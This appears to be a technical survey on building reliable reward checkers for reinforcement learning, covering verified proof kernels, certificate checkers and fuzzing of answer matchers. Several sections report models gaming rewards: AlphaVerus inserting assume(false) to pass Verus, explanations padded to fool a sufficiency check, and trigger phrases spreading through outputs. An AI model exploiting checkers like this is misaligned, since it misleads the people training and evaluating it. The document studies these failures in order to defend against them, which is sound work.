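The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean proof checkers, offers some evidence on how independent these programs are. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL, and tested them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Eleven entries, including Lean's own proof kernel, judged all 247 correctly. Twenty-seven, including those eleven, accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some of the 27 declined certain tests or ran out of time. The other nine accepted between one and six invalid proofs each.

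These mistakes were not independent. Six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof, although some entries are evidently versions of the same program. Adding another checker therefore helps less than its error rate suggests, particularly if its developers copied an existing design. A perfect score is also limited evidence that a checker is correct, because the suite includes known faults and developers can correct their checkers against it.

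The Arena also shows that a second check need not take long. Lean's proof kernel took 33.7 minutes of computing time to check the Mathlib library. The fastest entry, nano-lean, took 63 seconds and made no mistakes on the test suite.

### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much code in a day, so confidence in the proof depended on the proof checkers.

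Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the results that were available that evening:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Lean's proof kernel, module by module | Accepted all |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all, five of them after Sutherland raised a step limit |
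| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes on 64 processor threads |
| con-leche's comparison of the statements | All five theorems matched |
| comparator, and Lean's proof kernel on the export | Still running |

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. By then, comparator had confirmed the statement, and Lean's proof kernel and several other checkers had accepted the export. Two of those other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

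The variety of these checks matters more than their number. Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string fault that Trail of Bits described, so successful compilation alone would have been weak evidence. nanoda and con-leche worked on exported data, so hostile code in the source files could not interfere with them. Both relied on the same export tool, but lean4lean read the compiled files directly. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which uses the same family of models that helped find the proof. However, the files and commands were public, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same export.

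The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of its inductive types. A newer con-leche accepted it. If a reward program combined several checkers and ignored such abstentions, a model in training could avoid a strict checker by using a feature that the checker doesn't support. Giving no reward when a checker abstains prevents this, but it also denies reward to some valid proofs.

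## Evaluators proved correct against a formal semantics

Two of the programs that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche and con-ron, are verified evaluators with soundness proofs. An evaluator is the part of a reward program that checks or runs the submitted text, such as a proof kernel, an interpreter or a parser. To verify one, researchers write a formal semantics for its input language and prove that the evaluator agrees with that semantics. A proof assistant or program verifier then checks this proof.

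### A theorem about every input

For a checker, the central theorem has this form:

for every input b, if the checker accepts b, then b is valid under the semantics

For an interpreter, the theorem is that if running b returns r, then the semantics allows r as a result for b. Neither version depends on where b comes from, so the theorem covers both typical inputs and one that a model finds after 50,000 attempts.

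The soundness theorem does not guarantee that the checker returns a result. A checker that crashes or runs forever is still sound because it has accepted nothing, so the reward program has to treat both cases as rejections.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) compares formal verification with two other ways to keep errors out of a proof kernel, testing and writing a second checker independently. Testing is good at finding frequent errors, but soundness faults are rare and usually occur in cases the developer never thought of and so never tested. A second checker helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and several Lean checkers turned out to share faults. A soundness proof doesn't depend on a test or another checker happening to expose a fault, but it still requires trusting the semantics, the software that checked the proof, and whatever compiles and runs the evaluator.

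### Untrusted search with a verified check

Programs that solve difficult problems are very hard to verify, because fast solvers are large and change often. But a solver can often supply a certificate, which is extra data that makes its answer easy to check. Then only the program that checks the certificate needs to be proved correct.

SAT solvers are the standard example. They look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, where each clause is a set of alternatives and at least one of them must hold. If a solution exists, the values themselves are the certificate. If none exists, the solver has to supply a proof. Take four clauses:

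1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The first step of the proof adds clause 5, "x", and lists clauses 1 and 2 as its justification. The checker tests this step by assuming that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which contradicts clause 2. The second step adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and these values violate clause 4. The checker never has to search, because every step lists the clauses needed to check it.

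The soundness proof is again an induction. Any values that satisfy the original clauses also satisfy every clause the checker has added so far, and each correct step preserves this. No values satisfy the empty clause, so once the checker has added it, the original clauses cannot have a solution. (Some proof formats also allow steps that preserve only the existence of a solution, which takes a slightly different argument.)

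Simple as this is, unverified checkers get it wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports faults in three of them:

- lrat-check accepts an empty clause that names no reasons at all. It therefore "verifies" that the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" have no solution, although making x₂ true satisfies both.
- lrat-trim lets a proof use a clause that is always true, such as "x or not x", as if it forced a value.
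- drat-trim reads a number that starts with zero as octal, so −010 becomes −8. It then finds a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

If lrat-check supplied the reward for SAT problems, a model could declare every problem unsolvable, submit an empty clause and get full marks.

Tan, Heule and Myreen's cake_lpr, published in 2021, is a verified checker for such proofs. Its theorem guarantees that if the machine code reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, then the formula in the input file has no solution. The theorem applies to the machine code because cake_lpr is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. The remaining trusted base is mainly the proof assistant HOL4, the formal model of the processor, and the operating system that reads the file and prints the result.

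Philipp's own checker, which AI agents wrote in the programming language Rust, has this theorem:

accepted ⟹ there is a formula f with parse(b) = f, and f has no solution

Here b is the sequence of bytes in the problem file. Including the parser in the theorem rules out errors like the octal one, provided the grammar it follows is right. The checker was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on 29 proofs, and with a single thread it matched the speed of the unverified lrat-trim. Its guarantee is weaker than cake_lpr's because it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. It also relies on Verus, the program verifier that checked its proof. All the timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

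The annual SAT competition has required certificates for claims of unsatisfiability since 2013, according to *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024).

### Which rewards fit the pattern

A reward fits this pattern if a short calculation can confirm the answer given the right extra data. Optimisation problems often qualify. For example, a model might be asked to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2, and answer x = 2, y = 2, for a value of 10. To show that no other answer does better, it can supply the multipliers 2 and 1. Twice the first constraint plus the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, which a few lines of code can confirm.

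| Claim | Certificate | Work for the verified program |
|---|---|---|
| These values satisfy the formula | The values | Evaluate each clause |
| The formula has no solution | A list of justified clauses | Check each step |
| This solution of a linear problem is optimal | One multiplier per constraint | Add up the constraints |
| This theorem holds | A formal proof | Check each inference |
| Z(y) is at least a given number | A division of the parameter space, with a lower bound for each part | Check the bounds and add them |

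Designers can have an ordinary solver inside the reward program produce the certificate, instead of the model in training, and give a reward only if the verified checker accepts it. A fault in the solver can then deny the model a reward it deserved, but it cannot produce a false positive.

Without certificates, a fault in the solver directly affects the reward. Philipp found that clasp, a widely used solver for problems with logical rules, reported "optimum found" on one problem for a solution with cost (1, 2), although a solution with cost (1, −2) existed. A reward program that compared answers with clasp's would have rejected the better solution.

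A valid certificate can also be for the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, ignores commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. It reported no solution for a file whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, and it produced a proof. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because the proof did refute the problem Sundance had written down. The checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of using the solver's version.

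Many rewards depend on properties that have no known certificate (evidence short enough to check), such as whether an essay is good or whether a program does what its user wanted.

### Verified proof kernels

Lean4Lean, Carneiro's proof checker for Lean, is written in Lean, so Lean can be used to state and prove theorems about it. In 2024 the checker was complete, but its soundness proof was unfinished. Carneiro had defined the typing rules and proved some of their basic properties, but other properties were still conjectures and the treatment of inductive types was incomplete. The bug behind the false Collatz disproof was later found in the code for inductive types, and Lean4Lean had the same bug.

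Lean4Lean ran 20% to 50% slower than Lean's official proof kernel in Carneiro's tests. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the current version of Lean4Lean takes 40.3 minutes to check Mathlib, and the official kernel takes 33.7. The checkers with soundness proofs are faster than both, with con-leche taking 17 minutes and con-ron less than 10. Each declines 9 of the Arena's 247 tests and gives the correct result on the others. A soundness proof evidently doesn't have to make a checker slow. It can even help make one faster, because developers can try aggressive optimisations and use the proof to check whether they are safe.

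MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) does something similar for Rocq. In 2020, Sozeau and colleagues proved that a type checker for most of Rocq's core language was sound, and they later proved that it was also complete. They left out the module system and two other features. The proof assumes that every computation in Rocq's logic eventually stops. The result also depends on trusting Rocq itself, which checked the proof, and the software that turns the type checker into an executable program.

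Candle, by Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell (2022), is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light built on CakeML, and it has the most far-reaching theorem of the three. Its theorem is that every fact the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. This includes facts proved with user-written tactics, because the CakeML compiler runs inside Candle and ensures that only the proof kernel can create theorems. As with cake_lpr, HOL4 and the processor model remain in the trusted base.

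### Why a logic cannot vouch for itself

Each of these theorems depends on an assumption that the logic in question cannot prove, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check.

Gödel constructed a statement G equivalent to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G. This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and so be inconsistent.

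If Lean could prove, without extra assumptions, that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a false theorem, it could also prove that Lean has no proof of False, meaning that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can prove this only if it is inconsistent. Such a proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

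Researchers split the claim that a proof checker is correct into two parts. The first is that the checker accepts only what the rules of the logic permit. This is a statement about a program and can be proved in the ordinary way. The second is that the rules never lead to a contradiction, and proving this requires a stronger theory or an explicit assumption. MetaRocq assumes that computations stop, and Candle assumes a sufficiently rich universe of sets. Carneiro proved the consistency of Lean 3 relative to standard set theory with certain very large infinite sets added, but Lean 4 has features that this proof doesn't directly cover.

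The assumptions in the second part are about mathematics that logicians have studied for decades, and few expect it to contain a contradiction. The faults people found in Lean in 2026 were all of the first kind, where the code did not follow the intended rules.

Pen-and-paper proofs about such rules can be wrong too. While writing *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro found an error in the earlier work on Lean 3. One argument sorted typing derivations into numbered levels and required that substituting an expression from level j into one from level i give a result no higher than the larger of i and j, but the result can be as high as i + j. Consistency could still be proved another way. But the claim that every expression has essentially one type became a conjecture again, and the proof that the checker is correct needs some form of that claim.

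### Interpreters and parsers

When a reward depends on running generated code, the evaluator is an interpreter or a compiler. WasmRef-Isabelle is a verified interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers and servers use to run untrusted code. Watt, Trela, Lammich and Märkl (2023) proved in Isabelle that the interpreter's results agree with a formal version of the WebAssembly standard. The trusted base includes Isabelle, the generator that exports the interpreter as OCaml code, and the OCaml compiler.

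The developers of Wasmtime, a much faster WebAssembly engine, use WasmRef-Isabelle to find bugs by running randomly generated programs in both and investigating any difference. They had tried this with the official reference interpreter, but it was too slow. WasmRef-Isabelle is about as fast as a debug build of Wasmi, an unverified interpreter written in Rust. The designers of a code reward could similarly run a fast engine on every output and a verified interpreter on either a sample or all outputs that earn a high reward. Checking all the high-reward outputs is better at catching rare false positives.

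Most generated code is in Python, which has no official formal semantics. Anthropic has produced a verified interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust with a correctness proof in Verus, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. In tests on more than 1.7 million random programs, its results agreed with those of CPython, the standard implementation, in 99.95% of cases. The report describes the remaining cases, roughly 850 programs, as known edge cases. The proof shows that the interpreter follows a written semantics, but the evidence that this semantics matches CPython comes only from these tests. An optimiser could exploit the edge cases to gain reward.

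A reward program has to parse the model's output before it can check it. EverParse, from Microsoft Research and its partners, generates parsers from a description of a data format. The generated C code is proved never to read or write outside its memory and to accept exactly the inputs the description allows. Microsoft has used EverParse in Windows to parse nearly 100 types of network message, where attackers control the input. The trusted base includes the format description, the verification language F* and the solver behind it, the translator that produces the C code, and the C compiler.

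### Two bugs outside the proof of lean-zip

lean-zip, a data compression library written in Lean, illustrates how much the boundary of a proof matters. Ten AI agents built it and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that for any data of less than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when the blog's author asked a Claude agent to attack the library. The author removed the theorems and the documentation first, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs.

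The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum exceeds the largest 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares an enormous content size can trigger this error.

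The proof did not rule out the error because it models Lean programs mathematically and assumes that memory allocation always succeeds. This implementation gap also affects verified checkers, unless their proofs extend to the machine code, as Candle's does. A proof checker written in Lean, for example, runs on the same runtime.

The second bug was a crash in lean-zip itself. The part that reads ZIP archives used the size declared in the file without checking it, and tried to reserve several exabytes of memory. No theorem covered this part. The compression theorem would not have ruled out the crash, because it applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed, and somebody else had made this file.

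Similarly, in 2011 the Csmith project tested C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert, on random programs. According to kirancodes.me, it found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but did find some in the compiler's unverified front end.

The unproved part of a checker can be as small as the code that prints its verdict. Philipp tested altered versions of the SAT checker and found that one with its two exit calls swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The soundness theorem covered the decision but not the message. After the agents extended the proof to the choice of exit call, verification rejected all 23 such alterations. The few lines that print the message are still trusted without proof. For a reward program, the equivalent is the code that turns a verdict into a number and passes it to the training algorithm.

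### The falling cost of proofs

Verification used to take too much work for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

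Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann added that an invalid proof is virtually impossible to get past the checker, because the checker is small and itself verified. That was too optimistic, since most proof kernels in use have no soundness proof and several kernels accepted false proofs in 2026. Kleppmann's point about cost has held up much better.

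In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that watch for crashes. The project turned each test into a mathematical statement about all inputs up to a certain size. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's proof kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET reports roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

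EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

- They concern 239 test programs, and not everything the 123 libraries can do.
- Each test program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
- The programs are single-threaded and self-contained, and compiled for RISC-V processors.
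- The behaviour of Linux is a mathematical model, and the amount of memory is fixed.

Claude also patched some bugs, so in those cases the proof applies to the repaired code. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, so proving the absence of crashes is not enough for a reward program. One of the project's proofs does establish correctness, showing that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format.

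The proofs are about compiled code, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, takes the same approach for x86, the processor family in most servers. The work includes what may be the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, including its standard C library. Reward programs usually run on such servers, so this approach could eventually close most of their implementation gap.

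Philipp's project is closest to what a reward designer would need. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for three families of checkers. No person reviewed the code or the proofs, but people reviewed the specifications, and separate agents searched the specifications for counterexamples. One specification, for an intermediate language inside Verus, failed four of its six reviews, even though the agents' own tool reported full success every time. In the fourth review, two programs that read the same file split a specially crafted name differently, so the system certified a false claim. Nearly all the agents used the same model, and Philipp acknowledges that they may therefore make the same mistakes.

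Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a verification company and have an interest in this conclusion, but the failed reviews support it.

### No documented use in training

No published RLVR pipeline from 2025 or 2026 appears to compute its reward with a verified evaluator, though a company could use one without publishing it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and LongCat-Flash-Prover relied on Lean's official proof kernel, which has no soundness proof. Systems that generate verified code usually rely on verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, which translate a program and its specification into logical queries and pass them to a solver. Philipp reviews these systems and finds that all of them depend on both the verifier and its solver being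 correct.

That trust has already caused problems. One such system, AlphaVerus, learned to insert `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept anything that follows. The usual defence is to filter for such lines, but that can't help when the verifier itself is faulty. Philipp knows of three faults in a Verus version from October 2026 that let an ordinary-looking program pass with a false specification. In each case the solver's answer is correct but the translation is wrong, so checking the solver's certificates would not reveal the fault.

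Certificates would still remove the solver from the trusted base, for a moderate amount of extra computing time. Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 Verus programs, three of which were the checkers themselves. This took 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus had needed to verify the programs. The method covers only the features that those 20 programs use, and a model in training would soon write programs that use others. Those programs would get no reward until someone extended the checkers.

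The obstacles are smaller for training on Lean proofs, where designers could keep the official proof kernel and also require con-leche or con-ron to accept each exported proof. Both are fast enough that this should add little to the running time. This isn't yet an option for most other RLVR rewards, because they compare answers or run tests, and nobody has written a semantics that defines which outputs they should accept.

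## Answer matchers, test harnesses and other checkers without a formal semantics

A script that checks mathematical answers, tool calls or code determines exactly which outputs earn a reward, even when it has no formal semantics. Those outputs can differ from the ones its designers meant to reward.

### Accepted and intended languages

*Omni-R1* (2026), a system that reasons about images and text, uses a typical answer matcher. The matcher looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:" and removes stray spaces, punctuation and phrases like "Answer is" from the text that follows. It then compares the result with the reference, first as a number, then as a mathematical expression, and finally as text.

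For a given task, the accepted language A is the set of outputs that the script accepts, and the intended language I is the set that the designers want to reward. False positives lie in A but not in I, and false negatives lie in I but not in A. The script is sound if A is contained in I for every task. Ordinary programming choices can break this:

| Choice in the script | Output it wrongly accepts |
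|---|---|
| Take the first number in the text | "12 looks right, but the answer is 15", when the reference is 12 |
| Allow a relative error of 0.01% | 10,001, when the reference is 10,000 |
| Read a tool call with a standard JSON parser | A call that names two different recipients under the same key |
| Run only the tests shown in the prompt | A function that looks up the answers to those tests |
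| Count printed text as a result | A program that prints the expected answer and computes nothing |

The repeated key matters because parsers treat it differently. Python's standard parser for JSON, a common text format for structured data, keeps the last value, while others may keep the first or report an error. If the checker and the tool use different parsers, the checker can approve one recipient while the tool writes to the other.

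### Fuzzing deliberately faulty checkers

In June 2026, Ray measured gaps like these by fuzzing pairs of checkers. For arithmetic problems, tool calls and short Python functions, Ray wrote one checker with planted faults and one stricter checker, and ran both on generated outputs whose correct verdicts were known in advance. Ray then added the missing checks to the faulty version one at a time:

| Task | False-positive rate of the faulty checker | Wrong outputs still accepted after each added check |
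|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 100 of 120 → 28 (answer marker) → 28 (no contradictions) → 0 (tight tolerance) |
| Tool calls | 0.87 | 437 of 500 → 374 (tool name) → 187 (argument values) → 124 (no extra fields) → 62 (no repeated keys) → 0 (nothing outside the JSON object) |
| Code | 0.56 | 55 of 100 → 26 (ignore printed text) → 0 (hidden tests) |

Ray planted the faults and then generated outputs to trigger them, so these rates do not estimate how often checkers in real use go wrong. The tool-call cases came from eight kinds of mutation, and the faulty checker accepted almost exactly seven eighths of them, so its rate probably reflects how many kinds it missed. The stepwise results are more useful because they show which check removes which errors.

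Ray also let a simple learning algorithm choose among fixed answer templates. With the faulty arithmetic checker as the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of the chosen answers. With the strict checker as the reward, the average reward was 0.91 and the strict checker accepted 91% of the answers. The strict checker has not been proved correct, so this comparison cannot reveal a fault that both checkers share.

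Existing tools gave less dramatic results. math-verify, a widely used open-source library for comparing mathematical answers, accepted all 40 correct outputs and 10 of 60 wrong ones. Those ten gave the right value in ordinary prose instead of in a marked final answer, so they are wrong only under Ray's stricter contract, which requires the marker. A matcher built on the algebra library SymPy made no mistakes on the same 100 outputs, but it failed to parse 24 of them, compared with 10 for math-verify. jsonschema, which checks JSON data against a template, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so the test doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with the wrong values.

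### Equal answers, different verdicts

Fuzzing requires a correct verdict for every case. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, obtains verdicts by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, it has made a false negative, and no person needs to judge the case. This is known as metamorphic testing. Other rewrites change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, and reveal false positives. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers:

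| Checker | Equal answers accepted | Cases with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of text, number and algebra comparisons | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

The figures cover only the answer formats that each checker is supposed to handle. The cascade accepted every equal answer it could judge, so all its failures were crashes or parsing errors. math-verify's failures were rejections, often for trivial reasons. Both of its settings accept the LaTeX code for one half but reject the same code followed by a full stop. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. The two settings gave different results on 49.9% of the equal pairs, so two projects can both report using math-verify and have very different rewards. Xin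 did not train a model, though, and real outputs will not contain all these rewrites equally often.

The cascade also produced false positives because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The overall error rate on off-by-one answers, 16%, does not show this jump at 10,000. For a reference of 1,000,000, the tolerance admits 201 different whole numbers.

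### Random errors and errors a model can find

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, depend on the output's content. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The full stop and the tolerance threshold both cause systematic errors, but only the threshold leads to wrong answers being rewarded.

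Models can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation makes up for random errors, and found that sampling more outputs per prompt did not close the accuracy gap they caused in two small Qwen2.5 models.

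Training can amplify an exploitable error until it dominates a model's outputs. In another experiment in the survey, a language-model judge tended to approve phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

The effect of rewarding a trigger depends partly on the behaviour that accompanies it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because training reinforced bad behaviour along with the trigger. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers tended to spread only if their conditional advantage was positive. This is why rewarding "python" destroyed the model's arithmetic, while rewarding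 "Certainly" only limited it.

Some systematic false positives stay harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of coding problems in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. Accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, and the wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

### Seven imperfect checkers and an exact one

It is usually hard to measure what a model learns from an imperfect checker, because nobody has the true reward for comparison. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward. The model sees an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an action based on ten features such as the tool, the target and the user's role. It has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. With only 124,416 possible situations, a program can try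 them all and find every minimal set of features that determines a decision.

The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features determine a decision and the model cites eight features, including those three, precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the reward is about 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient gives the same explanation the maximum score.

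This sufficiency check is one of seven degraded checkers. The others are:

- outcome-only, which checks the decision but ignores the reasons;
- recall-only, which never penalises unnecessary features;
- extraction noise, which randomly misreads which features the model cited;
- coarse taxonomy, which cannot tell related features apart;
- stale policy, which lacks one of the rules;
- an LLM judge, which uses a language model to identify the cited features.

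Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each checker, while the exact checker scored every output without affecting training. The model started with a true reward of 0.731.

| Checker used in training | Selection error | True reward after training (one or two runs) |
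|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Extraction noise, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training policies.)

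Under the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten, while the check gave almost perfect scores. With the outcome-only checker, nearly every output already contained the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were usually equal and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The stale policy scored explanations far too low but ranked them almost correctly, and the model still learned.

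Checkers that score too high did more damage for a given amount of misranking than checkers that score too low. Arunkumar and colleagues fit

damage ≈ β · s · u

where damage is the loss of true reward relative to exact training, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that produced an update. The factor β was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. Their explanation is that an over-generous checker gives the model a bad behaviour to move towards, such as padding, whereas an over-strict one mislabels good behaviour and wastes part of the signal.

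The asymmetry is relative to s and u. In absolute terms, 15% noise, which made scores too low, hurt about as much as the sufficiency check. The formula comes from only 13 runs, and its constants did not carry over to a second implementation, where the ratio between the two factors was 3.2 (confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5) instead of 2.3. The sufficiency check did harm in all ten repeat runs, but less than half as much as in the original runs.

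Other evidence on random errors is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that in code-generation runs by Rad and colleagues, false positives were somewhat more damaging than false negatives when J was equal (final scores of 14.6 and 16.0 respectively, against 20.8 with a perfect checker). Arunkumar and colleagues report that false negatives were more damaging in the Qwen2.5 experiments with extra computation. A model can learn to pad, so finding a stronger asymmetry for padding than for random errors is not a contradiction.

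### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, designers can adjust the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that the checker accepts a wrong output with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the output contains. J is then 1 − a − b, and the corrected reward is

(r − a) / J

where r is the checker's 0 or 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted output gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A right output passes 80% of the time, so it earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average. A wrong output earns 0 on average.

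Standard GRPO cancels this correction when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for straying from the original model but does not change which outputs gain.

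In their experiments, the correction often helped. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, and correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. They estimated the error rates on about 1,500 labelled examples. They made half of these wrong by changing numbers in correct answers, and a model's own mistakes may look quite different.

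The assumption fails completely for exploitable errors. In the earlier example of a checker that accepts empty answers, J is at first so close to one that the correction changes almost nothing. Once empty answers dominate, the false-positive rate is close to one, but the estimate from before training is still one in 10,000. Even with an up-to-date rate, the formula treats an empty answer the same as a correct one, because the checker accepted both.

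Gupta and Joshi describe another correction that needs only the false-negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected outputs to a small checking model. When false negatives depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. It failed in a test where the wrong reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, even when given the true error rates. The survey found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive.

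Occasional access to a reliable checker helps more. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth training step, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use the checker on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Trusting only one side of the verdict

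Some checkers are much more reliable when they reject than when they accept. If a program fails a correct test, it is wrong, but passing a few tests proves little. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this difference on outputs from Qwen3-4B before training:

| Checker and benchmark | Rejections that were right | Acceptances that were wrong | Wrong outputs rejected |
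|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Constraint checks, logic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model checks itself, olympiad problems | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of rejected outputs and never directly reinforces accepted ones. This effect weakens once a rejected output is less likely than it was under the original model. Each update is proportional in size to the share of accepted outputs in the group. If every output fails, there is no update, because the group contains no sign of a better alternative.

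Averaged over five benchmarks, NOPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. On CodeContests, GRPO solved 37.2% of problems on the first attempt, while NOPO solved 26.9%, barely more than the untrained model. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0% and GRPO 48.5%.

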